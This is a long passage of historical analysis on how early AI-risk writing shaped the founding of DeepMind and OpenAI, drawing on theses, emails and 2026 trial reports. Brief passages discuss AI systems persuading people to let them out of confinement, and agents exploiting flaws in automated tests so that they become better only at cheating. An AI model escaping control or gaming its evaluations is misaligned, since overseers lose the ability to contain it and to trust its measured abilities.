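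Even a brief pause requires a lead or an agreement. A country two months ahead can't stop for six months and stay in front unless its rivals stop too, and those rivals may not trust an offer to share the results. Bostrom's book gives the example of the 1986 Reykjavík summit, where Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, because the Americans would not even share milking machines.

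## How did these ideas reach the founders of DeepMind?

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, is the best-documented link to these ideas. In his 2008 doctoral thesis, he quoted Good on the intelligence explosion and recommended the Singularity Institute's work. What the other two founders had read is less well documented. In a Stanford conversation published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis traced his interest in AI to science fiction, *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and biographies of scientists such as Alan Turing.

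### Legg's thesis

Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, tried to define intelligence in a way that would apply to any machine. He treated it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave each agent a score:

**score = sum over all environments of 2^(−*K*) × *V***

*V* is the agent's expected reward in an environment, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Simpler environments therefore count for more, and one that takes 10 bits to describe has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20. Legg's supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had already designed a theoretical agent called AIXI that earns the highest possible score, but it needs infinite computing power.

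The score measures how well an agent pursues whatever its environment rewards, not whether that goal is good. A machine could therefore score very highly and still be dangerous. Bostrom made a similar argument four years later.

Most of the thesis is mathematics, but in the last chapter Legg discussed whether anyone could build such a machine and whether they should. He thought it unlikely that the human brain was the limit. The brain runs on about 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time used 10 megawatts, and a wire on a chip carries signals about 4 million times as fast as a nerve fibre. These figures show room for better hardware, but not how to make it intelligent. For that, Legg considered scaling down theories like AIXI, simulating the brain, and artificial evolution. He did not know whether any of these would work, but he could not rule them all out. Since the effects would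 be enormous and ethical debate is slow, he wanted people to start preparing early.

Legg called the Singularity Institute perhaps the premier organization working on safe AI, though he noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. Legg in turn won the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize, according to his biography in *Machine Super Intelligence*, Upcoming's notice for a talk he gave in London in October 2009. He ended that talk with a slide about what might go wrong in the early 2020s, according to Wood's *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (2009).

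Legg disagreed with the institute about what to do. *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* reproduces part of a blog post he wrote that August. As Legg understood it, the institute wanted one centrally coordinated project to build a provably safe system, and he thought betting on a single design would almost certainly fail. He preferred an organization that would fund several promising teams and drop those that made no progress, while others worked on general safety ideas in the background. When one team began to make serious progress, everyone would concentrate on making its design as safe as possible. A reader compared this to the case for gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. The plan also depends on the leading team having time to change its priorities, which it may not have if a rival is close.

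### The Singularity Summit and the first investors

Legg met Hassabis in 2009 at University College London, and both spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010. Legg presented a practical version of his intelligence score, which tested programs on more than 1,000 environments. *Quantifying Artificial Intelligence* (2010), which the attendee Bayesian Investor wrote that month, calls Legg's talk the most interesting of the event. Hassabis spoke about using neuroscience to build AGI.

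The story of how they raised money comes from later accounts. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 magazine article based mostly on anonymous interviews, reports that Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the conference because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the investor who funded it. Hassabis later told the New York Times that he won Thiel's attention at a party by talking about chess, saying that the bishop and the knight are worth the same but have different strengths. According to Business Insider, Thiel met all three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million. That matches Hodson's figure of £1.4 million, out of £2 million that the company raised.

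Thiel did not share the institute's main worry. At the 2009 summit he had said that his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive, not a robot uprising. Jaan Tallinn, who did share the worry, invested later. He says his fund joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, although some accounts have him investing alongside Thiel at the start. The summit clearly helped DeepMind find money, but the investments are poor evidence that its backers accepted the arguments about danger.

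### The 2011 interview

The clearest record of what a DeepMind founder believed at the time is an interview that Legg gave to LessWrong in 2011, soon after the company started. Alexander Kruel had begun emailing AI researchers a standard set of questions about risk, and he later collected the interviews in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*.

In 2011, Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (December 2009) had reported a similar central estimate from him, about 2025 to 2028, but with a 90% chance that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036. His 2011 forecast therefore allowed for a much longer wait. Legg told TIME in 2023 that he had first made the prediction more than twenty years earlier, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*,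 and still held it. His account of the forecast's origin rests on memory, but the forecast itself is on record from 2009.

Kruel also asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. Legg thought people would probably die out eventually anyway, so he considered only extinction within about a year of human-level AI. He answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. This was not his overall estimate of the chance of extinction, because the question assumed that the AI was badly made. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He thought prolonged suffering was unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it "pretty efficiently".

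On takeoff, Kruel asked Legg for the probability that a human-level AI would make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years. Legg gave no numbers. He expected the people who understood the system to scale it up to something significantly superhuman first, and thought it would probably start to improve itself only after that. He said this self-improvement "could be very fast, could be impossible", and that even the best possible algorithms might gain very little from extra computing power.

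This differs from Yudkowsky's picture, in which the system itself moves past human ability. If Legg was right, a team of people would have to decide to build the first superhuman AI, and could in principle decide not to. Legg was as uncertain as anyone about what would happen after that.

Legg doubted that researchers could make AI provably safe before they knew how it would work. He called this a "chicken and egg issue" and expected purely abstract analysis to be "very shaky". A LessWrong reader objected that people can study a range of designs and check that they are safe without building any of them. In 2011 nobody knew which designs to study, which weakened this objection.

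He wanted much more money to go into reducing the risk, but thought culture was the bigger obstacle, since few researchers took the subject seriously. He also thought persuading them was dangerous, because by the time mainstream researchers were worried, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

When asked for a milestone that would mean human-level AI was within five years, Legg suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw sights and sounds and apply its understanding of one game to others. DeepMind's early research closely followed the first part of this milestone, learning games from raw input. Its program learned Atari games from the pixels on the screen, though Hassabis recalled that for months it could not win a point at Pong.

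Legg also used to talk to job applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. He told TIME he did this partly to see how they reacted, because many people found the idea "completely bonkers". He led the company's technical safety team, and in 2023 he gave a 70% chance that researchers would solve the alignment problem by 2028.

### What the founders asked of Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, a sale that alarmed Elon Musk. The founders wanted Google's money and computers without giving Google sole control of what they might build. Hodson reports that before the sale the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might exist. One anonymous source described the agreement as legally solid, and another said that all three founders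 sat on the board.

Five years after the sale, the companies had still not published the members' names, and DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind the more independent legal structure its founders wanted. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group.

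As Hodson describes it, the agreement was about who would control AGI once DeepMind had built it. Even a strong board could not have stopped another company from building AGI first, or relieved the pressure on Google to keep up.

### Slowing down near the end

Hassabis hoped developers would slow down when AGI was close. On DeepMind's podcast in 2022, he suggested they might then pause work on making systems more capable so that leading scientists and mathematicians could examine the systems in detail. This resembles Legg's 2009 plan to turn to safety once a team was making serious progress.

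By 2026 he described the plan as something he would have done with a magic wand. He told the Stanford audience that he would have preferred to build AGI in a research institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory, where the best scientists could criticize one another's ideas and understand each step before taking the next. This might have delayed AGI by ten years, but researchers could have used what they learned to build specialized systems like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, so people would have had some of the benefits in the meantime.

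Hassabis blamed chatbots for ending this possibility. He had not expected a program to learn so much about language from the internet alone, without acting in the world. Once programs could do this, companies had a valuable product they could improve by spending more money. DeepMind had also helped attract competitors when 280 million people watched its program AlphaGo win at the board game Go in 2016.

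Hassabis now sees two races, one between companies and one between countries, and fears a "race to the bottom" on safety. He compared it to a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody wants a catastrophe, but a company that takes longer to make its system safe falls behind one that doesn't. He said he had worried about this 10 or 15 years earlier. That is a recollection, but Legg's 2011 remark about an arms race shows that at least one founder had the same worry at the time.

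He proposes government regulation that can adapt quickly as the technology changes, with advice from the leading companies. These companies know the most about the latest systems, but they would be advising on rules for themselves.

Hassabis expects AGI in about 2030, give or take a year. At a Google event in 2026 he said that people would look back and realize they had been standing in the "foothills of the singularity". He explained at Stanford that by "singularity" he meant the era AGI would bring. He expects that era to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and to unfold over a decade instead of a century. That would be a slow takeoff by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, though Hassabis was describing effects on society, which could lag behind the machines' abilities.

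### Legg and Hutter on what comes after AGI

Legg returned to the subject of his thesis in June 2026 in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report he wrote with Hutter and twelve others. The report uses "AGI" for a system about as capable as the median person at most intellectual tasks. To count as superintelligence, a system would have to outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

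They describe four routes from one to the other, which developers could follow at the same time:

- **Scaling.** Developers use more computing power, more data and larger models.
- **New methods.** Researchers replace or greatly change today's way of building AI.
- **Groups.** Many human-level systems work together and achieve more than any of them could alone.
- **Recursive improvement.** AI helps to build better AI.

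Neither brain simulation nor a scaled-down AIXI is on the list, although AIXI still serves as the theoretical upper limit of intelligence.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending on computing grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms make each unit of computing about three times as useful. Together, these increase effective computing power roughly tenfold a year, or ten-billion-fold in a decade. If spending stopped growing, the cost of a given AI job would still fall about fourfold a year, so a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

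This doesn't settle how quickly AI would become more intelligent, because that also depends on how much computing each further gain in ability takes. That is Bostrom's question about recalcitrance, and the paper doesn't claim to answer it.

They list seven things that could slow progress or stop it:

1. Developers may run out of good training data.
2. They may run out of money, chips or energy.
3. Neural networks may not be enough.
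4. Research may get harder as the easy discoveries run out.
5. Systems trained on human ideas may be unable to form fundamentally new ones.
6. People may have no way to test abilities beyond their own.
7. Governments or developers may deliberately slow down.

The authors think the fourth obstacle may be minor. Keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but if AI could do the work, a company might start 20 times as many copies within hours by reassigning computers from other jobs. But the copies would still have to wait for experiments, and new chips would take time to make.

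They are more worried about testing. A group of agents under strong pressure to score well may find flaws in an automated test that its designers missed, as happened before the attack on Hugging Face. If nobody can measure superhuman ability reliably, repeated self-improvement could stall or make systems better only at cheating.

They think, with low confidence, that AI will either level off before it reaches AGI or pass fairly smoothly into a weak form of superintelligence. It would be odd for progress to stop exactly at the human level, because even if individual systems stopped there, large groups of them could probably do more. They cannot rule out an intelligence explosion, which would make the transition much quicker. Legg's view of the speed of self-improvement has therefore changed little since 2011, although he now has far more evidence about how AI systems work.

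The seventh obstacle, a deliberate slowdown, is roughly what Hassabis wished for. The paper says foresight, accidents or a public backlash could plausibly lead to one. But economic and military competition puts any country that slows down alone at a disadvantage, and the paper says global coordination may be unrealistic.

Their forecasts also assume that researchers will solve alignment well enough, which they stress is far from certain. If researchers don't, progress might be slower, because developers would find it hard to do research with systems they couldn't control.

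## How did they shape the founding of OpenAI?

In 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman published two blog posts about the danger of what he called superhuman machine intelligence. He was running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in startups, at the time. *Machine intelligence, part 1* describes superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and recommends Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing Altman had seen on the subject.

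Much of Altman's post follows the early writers. He thought a machine was more likely to be indifferent to people than hostile, and might wipe them out because most goals could make use of the resources people need. He compared this to washing our hands, which kills bacteria even though we don't wish them harm. Like Omohundro, he expected survival to be a useful subgoal for many programs. Like Yudkowsky, he noted that human brains look much like chimpanzee brains but produce very different abilities.

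Altman wrote that progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", or might be so gradual that people barely noticed. He called the growth of machine intelligence a double exponential, because programs and computers were improving exponentially and self-improving software would do the same. But multiplying two exponentials gives a steeper exponential. If people's work doubles a system's ability every year and the system's own work doubles it again, ability quadruples every year, or doubles every six months, for as long as this lasts. For the curve to go vertical, the doubling time would have to keep shrinking. The post shows that Altman took a fast takeoff seriously, but it doesn't strengthen the case for one.

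In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman called on governments to regulate the technology, and suggested that the United States create a new agency to do it. He wanted regulators to:

- look for groups that were training such a machine or already getting help from one, and have companies show their current capabilities from time to time
- require safeguards beyond a certain point, such as offline computers, outside code reviews and human approval for each round of self-improvement
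- require the first superhuman machine to do no harm to humanity, detect any others under development, and otherwise have no effect on the world
- fund groups that complied, especially for safety research
- work out how people could live with such machines in the long run, perhaps by merging with them.

He doubted the safeguards would prevent anything except accidents, since people would always be the weak link, citing thought experiments about an AI that talks people into letting it out of a box. He also admitted that nobody knew how to build the harmless first machine. As he described it, that machine could detect a rival but not stop it, so it would offer little protection against a second machine without the same rules.

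Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts of the posts, "especially Dario", meaning Dario Amodei. On the 2011 call with Tallinn, Amodei and another of the seven, Holden Karnofsky, had both been sceptical of the Singularity Institute's work. A third reader, Luke Muehlhauser, was then running the institute under its new name, MIRI. The list doesn't show who agreed with what, but Altman had clearly discussed the subject with people on both sides of the earlier debate. A reader of *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, a later reprint, pointed out that Altman wrote the posts before he had any money or reputation at stake in AGI. That makes them better evidence of what he believed than most of what he has said since.

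### From regulating AI to building it

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost certainly no, and that in that case it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf and the researchers would be paid as if they had joined a successful startup. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects this exchange and other messages made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it.

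A month later Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The new group would create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Safety would be "a first-class requirement". He proposed that five people govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

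Altman still wanted regulation, but it was now his second priority. He had been discussing an open letter about it with Musk, and he advised holding the letter back until the project was under way.

Altman wanted to be first and also wanted power to stay distributed, but being first matters most in a fast takeoff, when power is less likely to stay distributed. The two aims are compatible only if the winner can be trusted to give its advantage away, and a board of five wealthy men is a weak guarantee of that.

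OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015. Musk had insisted on promising $1 billion instead of $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, and had offered to cover whatever other donors did not. He eventually gave about $38 million.

### Musk's fear of DeepMind

Musk gave his account of the founding in April 2026, when his lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California. He testified that OpenAI existed because Larry Page of Google had called him a "specieist" in 2015, meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Page had predicted that AI would bring utopia, and Musk thought he was not taking the risks seriously. Musk also compared advanced AI to a very smart child whose parents can't control it once it grows up but can teach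 it good values first (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This is close to Bostrom's view that limits on a superintelligence would eventually fail, so its makers would have to shape its goals.

In his emails from the time, Musk was more concerned with who would win the AI race. Greg Brockman, who ran OpenAI day to day, had asked him how far to go in matching salary offers from Google and Facebook. In February 2016 Musk told him to do whatever it took. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Bostrom would have called such a mind a singleton.

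Three days earlier, Musk had guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating what he called "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Ilya Sutskever, whom OpenAI had recruited from Google, answered that the whole field still lacked key ideas and was doing badly with language. Sutskever was right about the timing. Musk said it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. That may be good business advice, but in a race where haste causes accidents, it gives each team a reason to hurry even when nobody is close behind.

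The fear lasted for years. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes a message from February 2018 in which Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, told Musk there was little chance of a good future "if someone doesn't slow Demis [Hassabis] down". Musk doubted that he could slow Hassabis down, and in December he wrote that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands.

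Hassabis and his co-founders had shared part of this worry, so they negotiated the ethics board with Google. Musk and Altman either did not know about the arrangement or did not trust it, and the board's secrecy probably contributed to that.

### Who would control OpenAI?

OpenAI's founders had the same argument about one another in 2017. In July, Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that the lab needed to go from 600 GPUs, the chips used to train AI, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought the hardware for AGI would ultimately cost less than $10 billion. He wrote that in as little as four years, each overnight experiment might use so much computing power that, with the right algorithm, there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". A donor-funded nonprofit could not easily raise that much money, so the founders began to plan a company.

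OpenAI (2024) says that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. In an email of 13 September, Musk put it a little more softly, writing that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly. He would appoint four directors and the other founders would hold three seats, but his share of the votes would fall to a quarter as the board grew to 16.

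However, nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, two votes could block a newcomer, and Musk's appointees would have four, so his control would diminish only if he allowed it.

A week later Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want this, but they no longer felt sure, because control had mattered so much to him in the negotiations. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. In the same email they asked Altman why he wanted the title of chief executive so much and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They also admitted that they hadn't raised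 the question of control sooner because of the prospect of money. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough.

OpenAI's founders worried that the company's share structure might produce a dictator, an unusual concern for people starting a company of about 50 employees. They worried because they believed Bostrom's argument that the first AGI could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, and they applied it to their own board.

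Musk left the board in February 2018. Joshua Achiam, who had joined OpenAI the previous year, testified that Musk told staff he was unhappy with their progress in overtaking DeepMind and wanted to move faster on his own. Several members of the safety team objected. According to Local News Matters, Achiam called a race to AGI unsafe, and Musk called him a jackass. His colleagues later gave him a small trophy of a golden jackass inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety."

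Brockman had made a similar point in an email to Musk that January, writing that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. The company's 2018 Charter made a public commitment along these lines. But Brockman's email also proposed custom hardware, a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020.

### What the trial showed about motives

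The jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, Fortune (2026) reports, and the judge dismissed the case. The jury did not decide who had been telling the truth. PBS reports that Musk promised to appeal.

Each side said it had wanted to keep AGI out of any one person's hands and accused the other of wanting control. Altman testified that when the co-founders asked what would happen to OpenAI if Musk died while in charge, Musk suggested that control might pass to his children (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Musk's lawyers argued that Altman and Brockman had wanted to get rich. OpenAI answered that Musk was trying to damage a competitor, since he now had his own AI company, xAI (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*).

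Documents from 2017 are better evidence than court testimony given nine years later with billions of dollars at stake. Brockman's private notes are especially useful because he wasn't trying to persuade anyone. Fortune (2026) quotes an entry from September 2017 in which he called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. He wrote that Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". He was evidently thinking about both control and money. His stake is now worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

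The founders' fear seems to have been at least partly real, since they discussed dictatorship and extinction in private messages that they had no reason to think anyone else would read. But it also gave ambitious people a moral reason to do what they already wanted to do. *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), another report from the trial, quotes the judge's remark that Musk, "despite these risks", was building a company in the same field.

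### Should AI be open?

OpenAI's founders first presented openness as their answer to concentrated power. In an interview at the launch, Altman said, "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." When the interviewer asked whether this would help a Dr. Evil, he answered that most people are good and that many AIs working together could contain the occasional bad actor.

Six days after OpenAI launched, the blogger Scott Alexander published a reply, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). It begins with an imaginary history in which people in the 1920s fear that one country will monopolize the atomic bomb. To prevent this, they design a bomb that anybody can build from car parts and mail the instructions to every household. Within a week, someone makes a mistake while building one, and the bomb destroys half the world.

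Alexander worried more about carelessness than about Dr. Evil, because he doubted that anyone could control the first superintelligence. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has less work to do, so he wins if the two are otherwise evenly matched. The hope was that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him a big lead. If Dr. Good publishes his work, he loses that lead, because Dr. Amoral can download the design and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing.

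The argument depends on takeoff speed and on how hard AI is to control. If AI improves slowly and people can correct it as they go, many groups will have similar systems, and sharing them helps to prevent a monopoly. Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made sense in that case. But if a system can go from cow-level intelligence to far beyond human ability in a month, everyone would have an AI only briefly before nobody could control any of them. Tests on the cow-level version would also reveal little about how the superhuman one would behave.

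He gave two main reasons to expect a fast takeoff. First, evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. Second, he thought human intelligence was limited mostly by things that don't affect computers, such as the size of a baby's head at birth, so after some basic discoveries, further gains might come from simply simulating more neurons. The first argument has the same problem as Yudkowsky's version, which is that most of the recent change came from accumulated knowledge, not better brains.

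Alexander's conclusion can hold even if a fast takeoff is unlikely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that takeoff is fast and control is hard, and that openness would raise the chance of extinction by 30 percentage points in that case. Openness would then add 3 points to the overall risk of extinction. To make up for this in the other 90% of cases, it would have to lower the chance of a lasting tyranny by about 3.3 points if tyranny is as bad as extinction, or by about 33 points if extinction is ten times as bad.

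Alexander was not very worried about monopolies. He pointed out that Microsoft had once seemed unbeatable, that governments break up companies that grow too powerful, and that the United States did little with its brief nuclear monopoly. He wrote that he would rather have constitutional government than be ruled by Google, but that extinction was a far greater danger. His argument about monopolies is the weakest part of the essay, because a company with a superintelligence might be much harder to break up than Microsoft, and Bostrom had warned that a bad singleton could last forever.

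On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers sent Musk a link to the essay and warned him that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger to the world. Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He accurately summarized the essay's argument that if takeoff is hard and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with a huge amount of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He did not dispute it. He wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing was still the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered, "Yup".

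This was less of a reversal than it looks, because the founders had never privately agreed to publish everything. In June 2015 Altman told Musk that they would keep discussing what to open-source and what not to. In November he planned a bylaw requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Altman's statements at the launch nonetheless gave the public good reason to think that OpenAI would publish everything. Bostrom warned that this strategy of publishing early while planning to stop later would do little to reassure rivals who saw through it.

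In his email, Sutskever said what to do if takeoff is hard, but not how likely that is. Brockman gave the more hopeful argument that March, when a fact-checker from Wired asked whether putting AI in as many hands as possible was the best protection against a dangerous AI. "If there are many agents with about the same capabilities", he wrote, "they could keep any one bad actor in check." He added that OpenAI did not claim to have all the answers and might not always share its research.

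AIs are unlikely to stay equally capable in a fast takeoff, so Brockman's protection would fail in the case that Sutskever had conceded was dangerous. Even equally capable agents can't stop every attack. Altman's first post had mentioned an engineered virus that spreads for a long time before anyone falls ill, and a thousand well-behaved AIs might not notice it in time. Brockman was also answering a question about misuse, while Alexander's main worry was that nobody would be able to control the systems at all.

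By 2018 OpenAI also had a commercial reason for secrecy. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, told Musk that progress came mainly from computing power, data and infrastructure. He said Google could immediately copy any new algorithm OpenAI published and run it on a far larger scale, so OpenAI's openness might be helping Google "for free". Alexander had imagined a careless stranger downloading the plans, but if Karpathy was right, Google, the company OpenAI had been founded to beat, was better placed than anyone to use them.

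### Did the warnings start the race?

Alexander ended his essay by worrying that competition already outweighed caution, and that OpenAI was an act of desperation by people who understood the danger. Critics have since argued that the warnings themselves helped start the race.

Legg and Hassabis met DeepMind's first big investor through the Singularity Institute's conference. DeepMind's success and its sale to Google frightened Musk, who had also read Bostrom, and he funded OpenAI to compete with DeepMind. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) says that he and Altman founded OpenAI largely to reach AGI before Google and Hassabis. OpenAI's founders added a team to the race and convinced it that a rival's victory would be a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, both changes usually make the race more dangerous.

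Altman has more or less endorsed the charge. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding when few investors would consider AGI, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was in a position to know why OpenAI was started, but he was also teasing a prominent critic, and his emails from 2015 don't mention Yudkowsky. The emails fit better with indirect influence, through Bostrom's book and the people who read Altman's drafts.

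Safety research may also have sped up AI development. In 2017 Christiano and co-authors including Amodei and Legg showed that a program could learn a task from people's choices between pairs of short video clips of its behaviour. They wanted to teach machines goals that nobody can write down, the problem behind Bostrom's examples of perverse instantiation. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Some safety researchers argue that this made chatbots pleasant enough to sell and brought in the money that now drives the race. Christiano replied in 2023 that training on good examples of dialogue would have worked nearly as well, that other developers would soon have found the method anyway, and that safety researchers needed it as a first step. His first point is plausible for early chatbots, but it is hard to know how long other developers would have taken to find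 the method.

The case against the charge is that AI was becoming valuable for reasons unrelated to the warnings. Sutskever wrote in 2017 that neural networks had been the right approach all along and had only needed modern hardware. He expected chips for deep learning to become ten times faster every year for the next four or five years. Karpathy thought the core algorithms had barely changed since the 1990s. If they were right, falling computing costs would eventually have made strong AI possible with or without the warnings.

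Companies that did not share the worries were already spending heavily on AI. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called Musk's fears "hysterical" and said that stories of dangerous AI seemed far-fetched, yet Facebook was paying one researcher $800,000 a year. In 2017 Sutskever estimated that Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000 GPUs and Google Brain about 100,000, while OpenAI had 600. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, testified that his company had followed DeepMind because neural networks promised breakthroughs in areas such as translation.

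The warnings therefore seem to have added at least one important competitor to the race, though they probably did not cause it. Without them, Musk would have had much less reason to fund OpenAI, and Altman might have invested in something else. OpenAI mattered because it turned language models into a mass-market product, and Hassabis blames chatbots for ending his hope of a slower, more scientific approach. Google's researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind those models, in 2017, so a similar product would almost certainly have appeared without OpenAI. I would guess it would have come one to several years later, though nobody can check. Whether the delay would have made the world safer depends on how much unused computing power would have built up in the meantime, and OpenAI later used that uncertainty to defend moving early.

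## Why did OpenAI argue for early release?

OpenAI was founded partly out of fear of AI, but in November 2022 it released ChatGPT to the public. Altman explained why the company was making AI widely available in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023. Those who read drafts included Christiano, Karnofsky and Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI.

Altman used "release" to mean letting people use OpenAI's systems, not publishing how they work. He wrote that the company had been wrong to think it should release everything, and that it now wanted to safely share access to its systems and their benefits. He also accepted much of the early writers' case. He wrote that some people in the field thought the dangers of AGI were fictitious, but that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential".

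### The case for short timelines

In the essay, Altman favoured short timelines with a slow takeoff, but nobody can simply choose how fast a takeoff will be. A developer has more influence over when AGI arrives, so the argument also depends on the claim that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon. Altman's reasons for this claim were coordination and hardware.

In 2023 only a few companies could train the strongest models, and most of them were American. Altman thought it was lucky that AGI seemed to need a huge amount of computing power, because the world would then know who was building it. That May, he, Brockman and Sutskever suggested that governments could set up a joint project, or that the leading developers could agree to limit how much AI ability grew each year. If AGI came later, more companies and countries would have to join any such agreement.

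The hardware argument is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose one copy of the first AGI needs 1,000 chips to run, and the world's stock of suitable chips doubles every year:

| | AGI arrives early | AGI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the world on the first day | 1 million | 10 million |
| Copies that can run on the first day | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Wait until 10,000 copies can run | 3.3 years | none |

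If the copies are as good at AI research as people, and the work can be split among them without loss of efficiency, 10,000 copies do in about five weeks what 1,000 do in a year. An AGI built later would therefore improve itself much faster from the start.

In this example, the ten-millionth chip arrives on the same date whether developers build AGI early or wait. Building it early gives people 3.3 years before that date to find and fix faults in a modest number of copies, while waiting gives them all 10,000 copies at once. Building early is better if people learn much more from a year with the real system than from a year of preparing for it, which is plausible and fits Cotton-Barratt and Ord's guess about safety research.

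However, the early copies would also be working during those years. Suppose they produce superintelligence after two years, while a late AGI would produce it within three months of arriving. Building AGI early then lengthens the takeoff from three months to two years, but it also brings superintelligence forward by about a year and a half. Someone who expects safety research to go well without an AGI to study could reasonably prefer to wait.

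### Why release the systems?

The hardware argument is a reason to build AGI early, but a company could do that in secret, so Altman needed a separate argument for iterative deployment, the policy of releasing successive systems to the public. He wrote that a gradual transition would let people see the benefits and drawbacks, adapt the economy and pass regulation "while the stakes are relatively low". If a company kept its systems private for years, the public would face the last one without experience of the earlier ones.

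OpenAI had some experience of working in secret. In *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), Altman recalled that the company finished training GPT-4 about eight months before releasing it in March 2023. Staff who used it every day wondered whether they were in a "collective psychosis", because almost nobody outside the company could tell them if they were overrating it.

Altman wrote that OpenAI was becoming more cautious as its systems got closer to AGI, and that it would change its plans if the dangers of release came to outweigh the benefits. One of the dangers he named was "accelerating an unsafe race". He also expected the final stages of the transition to go quickly even if it started slowly.

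### Soares's comments on the draft

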